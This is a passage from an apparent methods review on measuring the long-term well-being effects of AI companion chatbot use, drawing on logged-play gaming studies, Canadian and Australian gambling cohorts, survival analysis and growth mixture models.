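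Some people won't share their chat logs, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Cheng and colleagues invited 139 eligible people to donate, and 52 completed the study, even though the tool passed on only labels and usage data, not conversation text. Participants in *AI-Wrapped* worried that others would judge them. Donors in *The Rise of AI Companions* were more often single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more to them than non-donors. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no difference in ChatGPT use between donors and non-donors, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. However, that comparison covered established users of a general-purpose chatbot, and people with a simulated partner probably have more reason to refuse.

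Companies can avoid some of these problems because they hold the records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' answers to a short pop-up survey with their accounts and ran automated classifiers for emotional content on their conversations. It did so partly because survey answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do.

### What gaming research learned from company records

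Researchers who study video games long relied on players' memories as well. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) combined two weeks of playtime records from Electronic Arts and Nintendo with a survey. On average, players of *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* overestimated their time by 1.6 hours and players of *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* by 0.5 hours. Individual errors were large in both directions, with standard deviations of 11.8 and 15.8 hours. Differences in logged time accounted for only about 15% of the variation in players' estimates.

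Using logged instead of recalled playtime also changed one of the results. For every ten hours of logged play in two weeks, well-being was 0.10 SD higher among *Plants vs. Zombies* players (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.18) and 0.06 SD higher among *Animal Crossing* players (0.03 to 0.09). With recalled playtime, the *Plants vs. Zombies* estimate halved to 0.05 and its interval included zero (−0.04 to 0.14), so the study would have missed the association. The *Animal Crossing* estimate barely changed, at 0.07 (0.05 to 0.08). Random errors in recall usually weaken an association, but the size of the distortion is hard to predict.

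Johannes and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their results may reflect happier people playing more. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) linked six weeks of play records from seven publishers to three waves of surveys, for 38,935 players. It tested whether playing more than usual in one fortnight predicted a change in a player's well-being in the next. An extra hour a day predicted a rise of 0.03 points on a 13-point scale of positive and negative feelings (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) and a fall of 0.04 points in life satisfaction, measured from 0 to 10 (−0.15 to 0.09).

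Vuorre and colleagues conclude that the average effect is probably too small to notice. They put the smallest noticeable change in feelings at 0.26 points and calculate that players would need 17 weeks to notice the effect even if it accumulated steadily, which they consider unrealistic. But 17 weeks is a short time for a habit that can last years, and at the lower end of the interval, a loss of 0.09 points per fortnight, players would notice after about six weeks. The study suggests that a large effect within a month is unlikely but can't rule out a slow one, and Vuorre and colleagues call for longer studies.

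Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, looked further back. They surveyed 703 US adults once and obtained records of their play, totaling more than 140,000 hours across 150 Nintendo Switch games. The table compares people who had played an extra hour a day over the two weeks before the survey with others of similar age, gender, education and employment status.

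| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Difference per extra daily hour | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.05 |
| Current mood | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Depressive symptoms | −0.06 | −0.19 to 0.07 |
| General mental well-being | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |

They repeated the analysis for 12 periods, from the last hour before the survey to the last year. With four outcomes, this made 48 combinations, and every interval included zero. But the records covered only games from Nintendo and its close partners, so 37% of the participants' time on the Switch was missing, as was everything they played on other devices. Just over half of the participants had no recorded play in the two weeks before the survey.

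Players' opinions of their gaming were much more closely related to well-being than the hours they played. People who thought gaming supported their work, relationships and routines felt better, by about 0.24 points for each point on a seven-point scale. That doesn't prove the way people play affects their well-being, because someone who feels low may judge their gaming more harshly. Ballou and colleagues also cite research in which more depressed people tended to overestimate their smartphone use. This error can make use and depression appear linked when they aren't.

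### When is a null result evidence of no effect?

A confidence interval that includes zero may also include an effect large enough to matter, as in the four-week trial of a warmer chatbot. To show that any effect is negligible, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether every value in the confidence interval is smaller than that in either direction.

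Ballou and colleagues set the limit at 0.06 points per daily hour. They reasoned that people start to notice a change of about 0.3 points on these scales and that US adults have about five hours of leisure a day, so they divided 0.3 by 5. None of their 48 intervals fell entirely between −0.06 and 0.06, and the interval for current mood reached 0.19, more than three times the limit. They therefore describe the result as an absence of evidence for an effect, rather than evidence that there is none. Their summary calls meaningful effects lasting more than two hours after play unlikely, which seems a little stronger than these tests allow.

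The study would have needed about 2,400 people similar to its 703 for the mood interval to fit inside the limit, even if the estimate had been exactly zero.

Even a successful equivalence test would apply only to the average effect, which can hide opposite effects in different users. Effects could also cancel out within one person if an hour of rehearsing a difficult conversation helped and an hour of going over an old grievance hurt. Total minutes would then be unrelated to well-being, even though both kinds of use affected it.

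### Adding up past doses

To study cumulative effects, researchers have to combine many doses into one number. A general formula for cumulative exposure at the end of month T is a weighted sum:

E(T) = Σ w(T − t) × d(t), for t = 1 to T,

where d(t) is the dose in month t, such as hours of use, and w(T − t) is the weight for a dose that is T − t months old. In a plain total, every weight is 1, so an hour from last January counts as much as an hour from last week. In a recent window, the weight is 1 for the last few months and 0 for anything earlier. With exponential decay, older doses gradually lose weight:

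w(a) = 0.5^(a/h),

where a is the age of the dose in months and h is the *half-life*, the time it takes for a dose to lose half its weight.

Suppose that Anna and Ben each spend 60 hours with a chatbot in a year. Anna spends 30 hours in January and 30 in February, then stops. Ben spends 5 hours every month. With a half-life of three months, Anna's January hours are 11 months old at the end of December and have a weight of 0.5^(11/3), or 0.079. Her February hours have a weight of 0.099. Her weighted exposure is therefore

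30 × 0.079 + 30 × 0.099 ≈ 5.3 hours.

Ben's December hours still count in full, his November hours have a weight of 0.794, and so on back to January:

5 × (1 + 0.794 + 0.630 + … + 0.079) ≈ 22.7 hours.

Other weights give very different results for the same two people.

| Weighting at the end of December | Anna (hours) | Ben (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 60 | 60 |
| Last three months only | 0 | 15 |
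| Half-life of one month | 0.04 | 10.0 |
| Half-life of three months | 5.3 | 22.7 |
| Half-life of twelve months | 32.7 | 44.5 |

The comparison also depends on the date of measurement. With the three-month half-life, Anna's exposure at the end of February is 53.8 hours and Ben's is 9.0, and Ben doesn't overtake her until July.

The right weights depend on how the effect is thought to work. If a chatbot lifts someone's mood for an evening, a half-life of hours would make sense. If Anna lost touch with her friends during those two months and never reconnected with them, her early hours should keep most of their weight. The three-month half-life is only an illustration, since research on companion use has not established a half-life for any of its effects. A recent window is also odd in that a dose loses all its weight from one day to the next.

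Most studies don't have monthly doses. Zhang and colleagues measured use twice, about a year apart, and recorded zero use at follow-up for the 108 participants who had quit. That was correct for their current use, but it doesn't distinguish someone who had quit a week earlier from someone who had quit ten months earlier. As a check, the researchers replaced use at follow-up with various weighted combinations of use at the start and at follow-up. The link with lower well-being remained in every combination but was stronger when recent use had more weight. This might mean that recent use matters more, but participants reported recent use and well-being in the same survey, so confounding or reverse causation could also explain the stronger link.

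Researchers should choose the weights before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try more than one set and report whichever result seemed more interesting. If Anna and other early, heavy users were lonelier in December than Ben and other steady users, exposure measured as a plain total would have no relation to loneliness. With a three-month half-life, the lonelier users would have less exposure, so chatbot use would look protective.

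Testing many half-lives also makes false positives more likely. If there were no effect, 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Different half-lives give overlapping results, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Ballou and colleagues used a stricter 1% threshold for their 48 combinations, registered the plan in advance and described the comparison of periods as exploratory. A study of companion use could name one main weighting in advance, explain the choice and report a few others as checks. If theory gives no guidance, researchers could choose the half-life using data from half the participants and test it on the other half.

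## How did gambling research estimate risk that builds up over years?

A weighted total of past use describes someone's exposure, but it doesn't show whether people with more exposure later come to harm. Gambling researchers have studied this by following people for years and recording when each first developed gambling problems. Much of the evidence comes from two Canadian studies that began in 2006.

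### Two Canadian cohorts

A *cohort* is a group of people whom researchers follow over time. *Quinte Longitudinal Study of Gambling and Problem Gambling* (Williams, Hann and colleagues, 2015) describes a cohort of 4,121 adults who lived within 70 kilometres of Belleville, Ontario. A survey company dialled random telephone numbers and recruited 3,065 people from the general population and 1,056 more who were at risk of gambling problems. People counted as at risk if they spent at least 10 Canadian dollars a month on certain kinds of gambling, had played slot machines or bet on horses in the past year, or planned to gamble at a racetrack due to open nearby.

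In *The Leisure, Lifestyle, & Lifecycle Project (LLLP)*, El-Guebaly, Casey and colleagues (2015) recruited 1,808 people in Alberta, in five age groups from 13–15 to 63–65. They also added people who gambled more than most, which for adults meant spending more than $10 a month or gambling at least twice a month.

| | Quinte | Alberta |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at the start | 4,121 adults | 1,372 adults, 436 adolescents |
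| People at risk, recruited separately | 1,056 | 524 |
| Response rate | 21.3% | 5.4% |
| Surveys | Five, a year apart | Four, about 17 to 22 months apart |
| Adults who completed the last survey | 93.9% | 76.2% |

Few people develop a gambling problem in any one year, so a random sample would have produced few new cases. Recruiting extra people at risk yields more cases, but it also makes problems more common in the cohort than in the population. Low response rates weaken both studies. But the Quinte team kept nearly all of its participants, with a local office, surveys at the same time each year and payments totaling $180. Zhang and colleagues kept 37% of the Character.AI users in their survey for about a year.

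Both teams measured gambling problems with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). It has nine questions about the past 12 months, such as whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose. Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always), for a maximum of 27. A score of 8 originally marked problem gambling, but both teams also used a cut-off of 5, which agrees better with clinical assessments of people in the general population. Because the Alberta surveys were more than a year apart, a problem that began and ended soon after one survey might not have been recorded in the next.

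### Waiting for the first harm

*Survival analysis* is a set of methods for studying how long it takes until an event happens, such as a death, a divorce, a relapse or a first gambling problem. "Survival" means that the event hasn't happened yet. Researchers start with people who are free of the problem and check at each survey who has developed it. Some people drop out or reach the end of the study without developing it. Their cases are *censored*, which means the researchers know that they were free of the problem up to a certain date, but not what happened afterwards.

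Suppose a study begins with 1,000 gamblers and 20 report harm in the first year, leaving 98% unharmed. Another 380 drop out. Of the 600 who remain, 18 report harm in the second year, so 97% stay unharmed that year. The estimated chance of going two years without harm is 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.1%. Counting all the dropouts as unharmed would give 96.2%, and excluding them from the start would give 93.9%. The method uses each person's data up to when they left, but it assumes that dropouts had the same later risk as similar people who stayed. That assumption is doubtful in Alberta, where people with a PGSI score of 5 or more were more likely to drop out.

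The *hazard* is the rate at which new cases appear among people who are still free of the problem. To compare the hazards of different people, researchers often use the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂(t)),

where h₀(t) is the hazard at time t for someone whose characteristics, x₁ and x₂, are both zero. The model lets this baseline hazard rise or fall freely over the years. Here x₁ is fixed at the start, while x₂(t) can change from one survey to the next. Someone who buys only lottery tickets for two years and then takes up slot machines counts as a slot machine player only from the third year. To estimate b₁ and b₂, the model compares each person who develops the problem with everyone who was still free of it at that time. The quantity exp(b₁) is a *hazard ratio*. A ratio of 2 means that a one-point difference in x₁ doubles the hazard, and the model assumes that this ratio is the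 same in the first year as in the fifth.

### Three limits, five years

Currie, Hodgins and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting future harm from gambling over a five-year period*, applied the Cox model to 4,212 adults, 3,432 from Quinte and 780 from Alberta. All had gambled in the past year and had a PGSI score below 5 at the first survey. The researchers counted how many of three limits each person reached at that survey:

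- gambling 8 times a month
- spending 75 Canadian dollars a month
- spending 1.7% of household income.

In Quinte, 43% of the gamblers were under every limit and 14% were over all three. In Alberta, the figures were 63% and 6%, but the first survey there accidentally left out spending on lottery tickets, so some people probably seemed to be under a limit when they weren't.

The main outcome was moderate harm, defined as reporting at least two of seven consequences: guilt, betting more than they could afford, recognising a problem, health problems, financial problems, criticism from others and borrowing money to gamble. The other outcome was problem gambling, defined as a PGSI score of at least 5. The model adjusted for mental disorders, substance use disorders, stressful events and mistaken beliefs about gambling, all measured at the start. It also included two covariates that changed over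 time, which were how many types of gambling the person did and whether they played gambling machines or casino games. Currie and colleagues left out age and sex because they wanted to study risks that people can change.

| Result | Quinte | Alberta |
|---|---|---|
| Free of moderate harm after five years, under every limit | 95% | 96% |
| Free of moderate harm after five years, over all three | 83% | 85% |
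| Hazard ratio for moderate harm, per limit exceeded | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.4) | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.6) |
| Hazard ratio for problem gambling, per limit exceeded | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.1) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The last interval is wide because only 38 people in the Alberta sample became problem gamblers, compared with 54 in Quinte. Several covariates also predicted harm, and having a mental disorder at the start raised the hazard more than exceeding one limit did.

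The results from the two cohorts were very similar, but Currie and colleagues had derived the limits from these same cohorts, and limits usually perform better in the data that produced them than in new data. People were also classified only by their gambling at the first survey, so someone who quit gambling a month later still counted as a heavy gambler for five years. This probably weakened the association.

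### What one month would have shown

Suppose that each group in Quinte had a constant hazard. The share of people still free of harm after t months would then be

S(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the monthly hazard. For people under every limit, λ is −ln(0.95)/60, or 0.00085. For people over all three, it is −ln(0.83)/60, or 0.0031. The ratio between them is 3.6, which sounds like a difference that would be hard to miss. The table shows how many cases to expect in groups of 1,000.

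| Follow-up | Under every limit | Over all three limits |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| One year | 10 | 37 |
| Five years | 50 | 170 |

In a one-month study, there would be an 18% chance that the heavy gamblers had no more cases than the light ones, and the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in 20. After a year, the researchers would detect the difference more than nine times in ten. A month-long chatbot trial of the same size could just as easily miss a tripled risk.

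The ratio of 3.6 is not adjusted for other differences between the groups. In the adjusted model, exceeding all three limits multiplies the hazard by about 1.3³, or 2.2, so part of the gap seems to come from those differences. But the adjustment may also remove some of the real effect, because heavy gambling could lead people to try more types of game, and the model treats the number of types as a separate influence.

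A constant hazard also means that the fifth year is no more dangerous than the first. To show that gambling's effect on a person accumulates, researchers would need to find that the hazard rises with past exposure. They could, for example, compare people who gamble equally heavily now but have done so for one year or for five. Currie and colleagues did not test whether the hazard rises in this way.

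### How Australian researchers chose their limits

Dowling, Youssef and colleagues (2021), in *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits*, used surveys of 11,597 people in Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory. They defined harm as at least two of the same seven consequences. For every possible cut-off, they calculated its *sensitivity*, the share of harmed gamblers above it, and its *specificity*, the share of unharmed gamblers below it. They then chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1.

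For spending in Tasmania, the limit was 615 Australian dollars a year, with a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.77. About 37 in every 1,000 Tasmanian gamblers reported harm, and of those 37, about 29 would be above the limit and 8 below it. About 220 gamblers who reported no harm would also be above it, so only about 12% of the people above the limit reported harm.

The Youden index weights the two kinds of error equally, which is a value judgement. The limit fell to $169 when Dowling and colleagues prioritized catching harmed gamblers, and rose to $2,306 when they prioritized not alarming unharmed ones. They recommend neither figure, but the two limits come from the same data and differ by a factor of nearly 14.

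They tested the Tasmanian limits on 2,027 people surveyed in 2011, of whom 1,039 took part again in 2013 and 820 in 2014. The table shows *odds ratios*, which compare the odds of harm (the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) for people who were above each limit in 2011 with the odds for those who were below it.

| Limit | Odds ratio for harm in 2013 | Odds ratio for harm in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
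| 30 times a year | 6.1 (1.4 to 27.0) | 14.3 (3.2 to 62.6) |
| $615 a year | 14.2 (2.3 to 86.4) | 3.5 (0.6 to 22.1) |
| 1.68% of personal income | 15.4 (2.6 to 92.2) | 21.1 (4.6 to 97.9) |
| Two types of gambling | 2.8 (0.5 to 15.6) | 1.2 (0.4 to 4.0) |

These ratios are much larger than the Canadian ones, but the intervals are so wide that the true effects could be modest. Dowling and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education and country of birth, but not for harm in 2011, so some of the people harmed in 2013 may already have had the same problem then.

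Canada's official Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines advise people to gamble no more than 1% of household income, to gamble no more than four days a month, and to avoid regularly playing more than two types of game. They draw on Hodgins, Young and colleagues (2022), *Lower-risk gambling limits*, which analyzed data from eight countries. For a household with an income of $70,000, 1% is $58 a month. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Lower-Risk Gambling Limits in the Canadian National Study* instead based its limits on harm that occurred later. Its spending limit was 3.4% to 6.4% of income, or about $200 to $370 a month for the same household. Its other limits were close to the official ones.

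### Does heavy gambling cause the harm?

High spending may be an early symptom of losing control rather than the cause of the later harm (reverse causation). Currie and colleagues excluded people with a PGSI score of 5 or more, but they kept those with scores from 1 to 4 and didn't adjust for the score, so someone who already reported two consequences at the first survey could stay in the sample.

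A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose spending has no effect, and the five-year risk of harm is 30% for people with early symptoms and 3% for everyone else. If 7% of the light gamblers and 52% of the heavy gamblers had early symptoms, 5% of the light gamblers and 17% of the heavy gamblers would come to harm, the same rates as in the Quinte results.

The evidence from Quinte is mixed on whether early symptoms explain the link between intensive gambling and later problems. Williams and colleagues found that already being an at-risk or problem gambler was the best single predictor of a future gambling problem, ahead of gambling intensity. But early symptoms mattered more for problems that continued or returned than for first problems, and intensive gambling was the strongest and most consistent predictor of problems at the next survey. This makes it less likely that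 symptoms explain the whole link. El-Guebaly and colleagues fitted a model in which gambling behaviour influences problem gambling, and found a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.33 between the two. The model fits the data acceptably, but it can't confirm the direction of the effect because that direction was built into the model.

Repeating Currie and colleagues' analysis with only those who scored 0 at the start would be a stronger test. Studying an outside event that changed how much people gambled would be better still. The Quinte study was originally meant to do this by measuring the effects of the new racetrack and its 200 slot machines, but neither was built.

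Spending and frequency are also self-reported. Gamblers gave their net wins or losses in a typical month, which many of them probably don't know. To calculate frequency, Currie and colleagues added up the figures for each type of gambling, so someone who bought a lottery ticket and a scratch card on one shopping trip each week would reach the limit of 8 times a month. Spending and harm can also overlap. Betting more than one can afford is one of the seven consequences, although *One size does not fit all*, a study of loss limits, classifies it as gambling behaviour. A person with a low income could hardly exceed the income limit for long without also coming closer to meeting the definition of harm.

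### Could there be a limit for chatbot use?

The obvious chatbot counterpart to a gambling spending limit would be a limit on minutes. But while a lost dollar is a cost to the gambler however enjoyable the evening was, a minute with a chatbot may help, harm or do neither, depending on what the person would otherwise have done. Thirty minutes could replace a call to a friend, or half an hour of lying awake and worrying. Gambling limits also use a share of income to account for what people can afford. The closest equivalent for chatbots would be a share of free time, but that wouldn't show what the time replaced either.

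Dowling, Wennberg and colleagues (2025), in *Striving Towards National Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines*, studied 705 Swedish gamblers and found that hours of play were associated with harm even after adjusting for spending. Their time limit was 6 to 15 hours a month, whereas earlier studies in other countries had arrived at about 7 hours a year. Nearly half of the Swedish sample had a gambling disorder, which probably explains much of the difference. Similarly, a limit based on members of a Replika forum could be unsuitable for ordinary ChatGPT users.

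Researchers could look for measures that more closely track what users give up, such as conversations after the user's normal bedtime or hours taken from time with friends. But the more closely a measure tracks these losses, the more it overlaps with the harm it is supposed to predict. For example, a study can't use lost sleep as both the exposure and the outcome. It could instead use late-night conversations in one month to predict depression or failed attempts to cut down in later months, among people who had neither at the start.

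A single cut-off also assumes that more use means more risk. If people who talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day do better than both non-users and heavy users, the Youden index could still produce a cut-off, but it would hide the benefit of use below that level. Researchers should therefore plot the risk at each level of use before choosing a limit. They should also record changes in use. Sundqvist and Wennberg (2026), in *Problem gambling and affected others*, tracked a similar change in exposure by grouping 2,814 Swedes according to whether they had never known, no longer knew, newly knew or still knew someone with a gambling problem. Of those who had never known someone with a gambling problem, 6.3% had difficulty paying everyday expenses, compared with 14.6% of those whose exposure had ended. Grouping chatbot users in the same way could show whether a harm persists after people stop.

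The study would have to be large. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 460 cases of harm to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.3 between two groups of equal size. If 5% of the lighter users came to harm over five years, researchers would need to follow about 8,000 people for all five years, or about 39,000 for one year, before allowing for dropouts. A chatbot company could easily reach those numbers and would also have logs, but a limit based on logs might not suit people who judge their use from memory. Dowling, Wennberg and colleagues note that studies of gambling websites' customer data have produced higher limits than surveys have. With either measure, researchers would need to test the limit on a new group of users and retest it when the chatbot's behaviour changed.

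## How do researchers chart different users' paths over time?

Survival analysis works for harms that have a first occurrence, such as a first gambling problem, but not for loneliness, which can grow slightly every month for a year without crossing any threshold. To study gradual changes like this, researchers use panel studies to follow each person's score over several surveys. The path of that score is called a *trajectory*.

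### A line for every person

The simplest model of trajectories, a linear *growth curve*, gives each person a straight line:

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ + bᵢ × t + eᵢ(t),

where yᵢ(t) is person i's score in month t, aᵢ is their starting level and bᵢ is their slope, the change per month. The error, eᵢ(t), is the noise that pushes a single score off the line. An ordinary regression would estimate one slope for everybody. A growth curve usually has *random slopes*, which means that the slope can differ from person to person. The model estimates the average slope and how widely slopes vary, normally on the assumption that they follow a bell curve.

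An average can hide large changes in a small group of users. Suppose nine in ten companion users don't change, while one in ten becomes lonelier by 0.10 SD a month. After a year, average loneliness has risen by only 0.12 SD, but loneliness in the affected tenth has risen by 1.2 SD, enough to move someone from the median to about the 88th percentile of the population.

The spread of the slopes would correctly show that users differ, but the model would describe those differences poorly. In this example, the slopes' standard deviation is 0.03 SD a month, three times their average. A bell curve with that average and spread would imply that 37% of users became less lonely over the year, and that only about one in 740 worsened by 1.2 SD or more. In fact, nobody improved, and one in ten worsened by that much.

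Change may also speed up or slow down. Researchers can allow for this by adding the term cᵢ × t² to each person's line. If someone's loneliness rises at first and cᵢ is negative, the rise gradually slows.

### How many surveys are enough?

A straight line can pass through any two points, so two surveys can't separate a person's real change from error. A third shows researchers how far scores fall from the line, which makes three the practical minimum. A curve needs at least four for the same reason. Four surveys give a total of 14 averages, variances and covariances. A straight-line model typically estimates nine quantities from them, which leaves five *degrees of freedom* to test whether the model fits. A curved model estimates 13, which leaves one.

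More surveys can also make the estimate of each person's slope more precise. The table uses the loneliness scale from earlier, with an assumed reliability of 0.85 and the usual 95% standard for a reliable change.

| Surveys in one year | Typical error in a person's yearly change | Chance of detecting a rise of 1.2 SD in one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start and end) | 0.55 SD | 59% |
| 3 (every six months) | 0.55 SD | 59% |
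| 5 (every three months) | 0.49 SD | 69% |
| 13 (every month) | 0.34 SD | 94% |

The third survey doesn't improve the first two columns of results, because a point exactly halfway along a line doesn't help estimate the line's slope. It is useful for checking the model. The figures for monthly surveys are probably too optimistic, since they assume independent errors even though a bad spell can affect two surveys in a row.

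### Sorting people into groups

If a small group is getting worse while everyone else stays the same, researchers may want a model that can identify groups. A *growth mixture model* assumes that the population contains several hidden groups, each with its own average starting level and slope, and that people vary around their group's average. *Latent class growth analysis* makes the stricter assumption that everyone in a group follows the same line, apart from error. Both methods estimate each group's size and each person's probability of belonging to it.

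To choose the number of groups, researchers usually fit models with one group, two groups and so on, then compare them with an index such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as fit improves and rises with complexity. In principle, they choose the model with the lowest BIC. *Modeling Early Gambling Behavior Using Indicators from Online Lottery Gambling Tracking Data* tried one to eight groups on account records, and the BIC was still falling at eight. The study settled on five because the seven- and eight-group solutions were unstable and a sixth group added little to the interpretation, though six would also have been a reasonable choice.

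A more serious problem is that these models can report groups that don't exist. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* (Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues, 2020) explains that statisticians use mixtures either to find real subgroups or to describe an oddly shaped distribution by adding several bell curves together. Both uses rely on the same fit statistics, so a good fit doesn't show whether the subgroups are real. If everyone belongs to one population but a few people have very high scores, adding a second bell curve to cover those scores will improve the fit, and the analysis will report a "high-risk group". Companion research is especially prone to this error because most people score near the bottom of the scales for dependence and problematic use.

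Guerra-Peña and colleagues simulated 6,000 data sets, each with five measurements from a single population, and counted how often the analysis wrongly indicated two groups. Only a model that allowed for both skewness and heavy tails kept false positives below 5% in every condition. In earlier simulations that they cite, using the BIC to choose the number of groups produced too many groups in large samples with non-normal data. Fitting straight lines to curved growth can also create false groups.

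*Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* shows that the choice of scale can change the groups researchers find. Its example is body mass index, which has a long upper tail. After a logarithmic transformation shortened the tail, the largest group followed almost the same path as before, but its share fell from 88% to 75%. The smaller groups, which are usually the ones of interest in a study of harm, changed.

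Researchers can check their groups by repeating the analysis in a new sample, or by fitting the model to half the participants and testing how well it predicts the other half's scores. These checks catch groups that arose by chance but may miss those caused by skewed scores, because the new sample will have the same long tail and produce the same false group. It therefore makes sense to refit the model on a transformed scale or with a distribution that allows for skewness.

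Researchers can also check whether the groups differ on something that wasn't used to form them, such as sleep records or a friend's account. This check can mislead, because people at the high end of any symptom scale tend to sleep worse, whether or not they form a distinct group. The groups are more convincing if group membership predicts sleep better than each person's starting symptom level and rate of change do.

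### Paths in gaming and gambling

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Internet Gaming Disorder in Early Adolescents*, fitted growth curves to four surveys of 316 Chinese pupils, who were 11 or 12 on average at the start. Symptoms of gaming disorder rose over three years, but the rise slowed. Pupils who started with more depression also started with more gaming symptoms, and if their depression rose faster, their gaming symptoms tended to rise faster too (standardised coefficient 0.54). The researchers treated depression as the predictor, but they estimated both slopes over the same three years, so the results can't show which came first.

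The details of the curve are uncertain. The straight-line model fitted very badly and the curved one almost perfectly, but the curved model had only one degree of freedom, so it was almost bound to fit well. It also produced a negative variance for the curvature. A real variance can't be negative, and such an estimate often means that a model is too complex for its data. The results on sex differences are also unclear. The paper reports that boys started with more symptoms, but it reports a faster rate of change for boys in one place and a larger increase for girls in another.

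In *Gaming disorder symptoms and psychiatric comorbidity from adolescence to early adulthood*, Savander, Olofsdotter and colleagues (2026) cover a much longer period. They surveyed a Swedish cohort four times between 2012 and 2021, when participants were about 14 at the first survey and 23 at the last. The average symptom score fell from 6.6 to 3.2. Using a growth mixture model of 1,721 people, they nevertheless identified a group of 74 (4.3%) whose symptoms rose and had passed the screening cut-off of 19 by the final survey. This is close to the one-in-ten example, except that the average here improved.

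It is less certain that those 74 people are a distinct group. Scores were heavily skewed, and a five-group model fitted somewhat better, but Savander and colleagues rejected it because some of its groups were too small. Psychiatric diagnoses can help test the grouping because the model did not use them to form the groups. People in the rising group had 2.9 times the odds of reporting a diagnosis compared with the low-symptom group (95% interval 1.5 to 5.8). People in a group with moderate, stable symptoms had 2.5 times the odds compared with the same low-symptom group (1.8 to 3.7), so the diagnoses hardly distinguish the rising group from the moderate one.

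Chamberlain, Stochl and Grant (2020), in *Longitudinal subtypes of disordered gambling in young adults identified using mixed modeling*, followed 575 American gamblers aged 18 to 29 for three years and also found three groups. The 32 people in the high-harm group averaged 5.9 of the nine symptoms of gambling disorder at the start and 4.0 at the end. The intermediate group's average fell from 3.1 to 1.5, and the low-harm group's from 0.7 to zero. All three groups improved on average, so they differed mainly in how many symptoms they had.

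Gambling harm increased for only 27 participants, 19 of whom were in the low-harm group. A company that monitored only its high-harm users would have missed most of these people, although some of the increases it missed were probably small and started from a low level. The later results are uncertain because only 166 people remained in the third year. If all groups dropped out at the same rate, about nine of the 32 high-harm gamblers were left.

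Bowden-Jones, Hook and colleagues (2022), in *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom*, give the small size of this group as a reason for larger studies. A study would have to recruit about 3,600 gamblers to include 200 such people, and more than 12,000 to still have 200 after three years if participants dropped out at the same rate.

Sagoe, Pallesen and colleagues (2017), in *The Relationships between Mental Health Symptoms and Gambling Behavior*, found three groups in similar proportions among Norwegians surveyed at ages 17, 18 and 19.

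| Study | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming in Sweden (Savander and colleagues) | 83.4%, low and falling | 12.3%, moderate and stable | 4.3%, high and rising |
| Gambling in the US (Chamberlain and colleagues) | 75.0%, almost no symptoms | 19.5%, moderate and falling | 5.6%, high but falling |
| Gambling in Norway (Sagoe and colleagues) | 71.1%, no gambling | 23.8%, gambling without risk | 5.1%, risky or problem gambling |

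The similarity between the studies is weak evidence that the groups are real, because a mixture model will tend to produce a large group, a medium one and a small one on any scale where most people score near zero and a few score very high. In addition, the smallest group got worse in Sweden but better in the US.

### Do problems last?

Researchers can also define the groups in advance and study how people move between them. In *A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* (2018), Krossbakken, Pallesen and colleagues surveyed Norwegians three times, starting at age 17. They classed people as addicted gamers if they reported all four core signs (relapse, withdrawal, conflict and problems due to gaming), and as problem gamers if they reported two or three. Engaged gamers thought about games a lot, played more and more, and used games to change their mood, but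 had at most one core sign. The table shows the estimated chances of moving between categories, which the researchers interpret as chances over two years.

| Starting category | Engaged | Problem | Addicted | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 52% | 20% | 2% | 26% |
| Problem | 16% | 59% | 8% | 17% |
| Addicted | 0% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| None of these | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Of the addicted gamers, 35% stayed addicted and another 53% became problem gamers, so 88% still had at least two core signs. Engaged gamers rarely became addicted, which supports the view that enthusiasm and addiction are different. However, addicted gamers had 4.6 times the odds of missing both later surveys, so the estimates for them are based on few people.

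The *hidden Markov model* that Krossbakken and colleagues used also can't show whether a problem becomes harder to escape the longer it lasts. The model estimates people's underlying categories from their imperfect answers and assumes that the next category depends only on the current one. Under that assumption, someone who has been addicted for three years is as likely to recover as someone who has been addicted for one.

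In the earlier studies that Krossbakken and colleagues cite, estimates of how often problematic gaming persists over two years range from under 1% to 84%. *The temporal stability of problematic gaming and gaming disorder* (Sun, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 longitudinal studies and estimated that 43–45% of people with problematic gaming still met the threshold after one year and 34–38% after two. If everyone had a 44% chance of persisting each year and nobody relapsed, only about 19% would remain after two years. The higher two-year estimate suggests that some people's problems are much more persistent than others', or that people often drop below the threshold and return. This comparison is rough because the one-year and two-year estimates come from different sets of studies.

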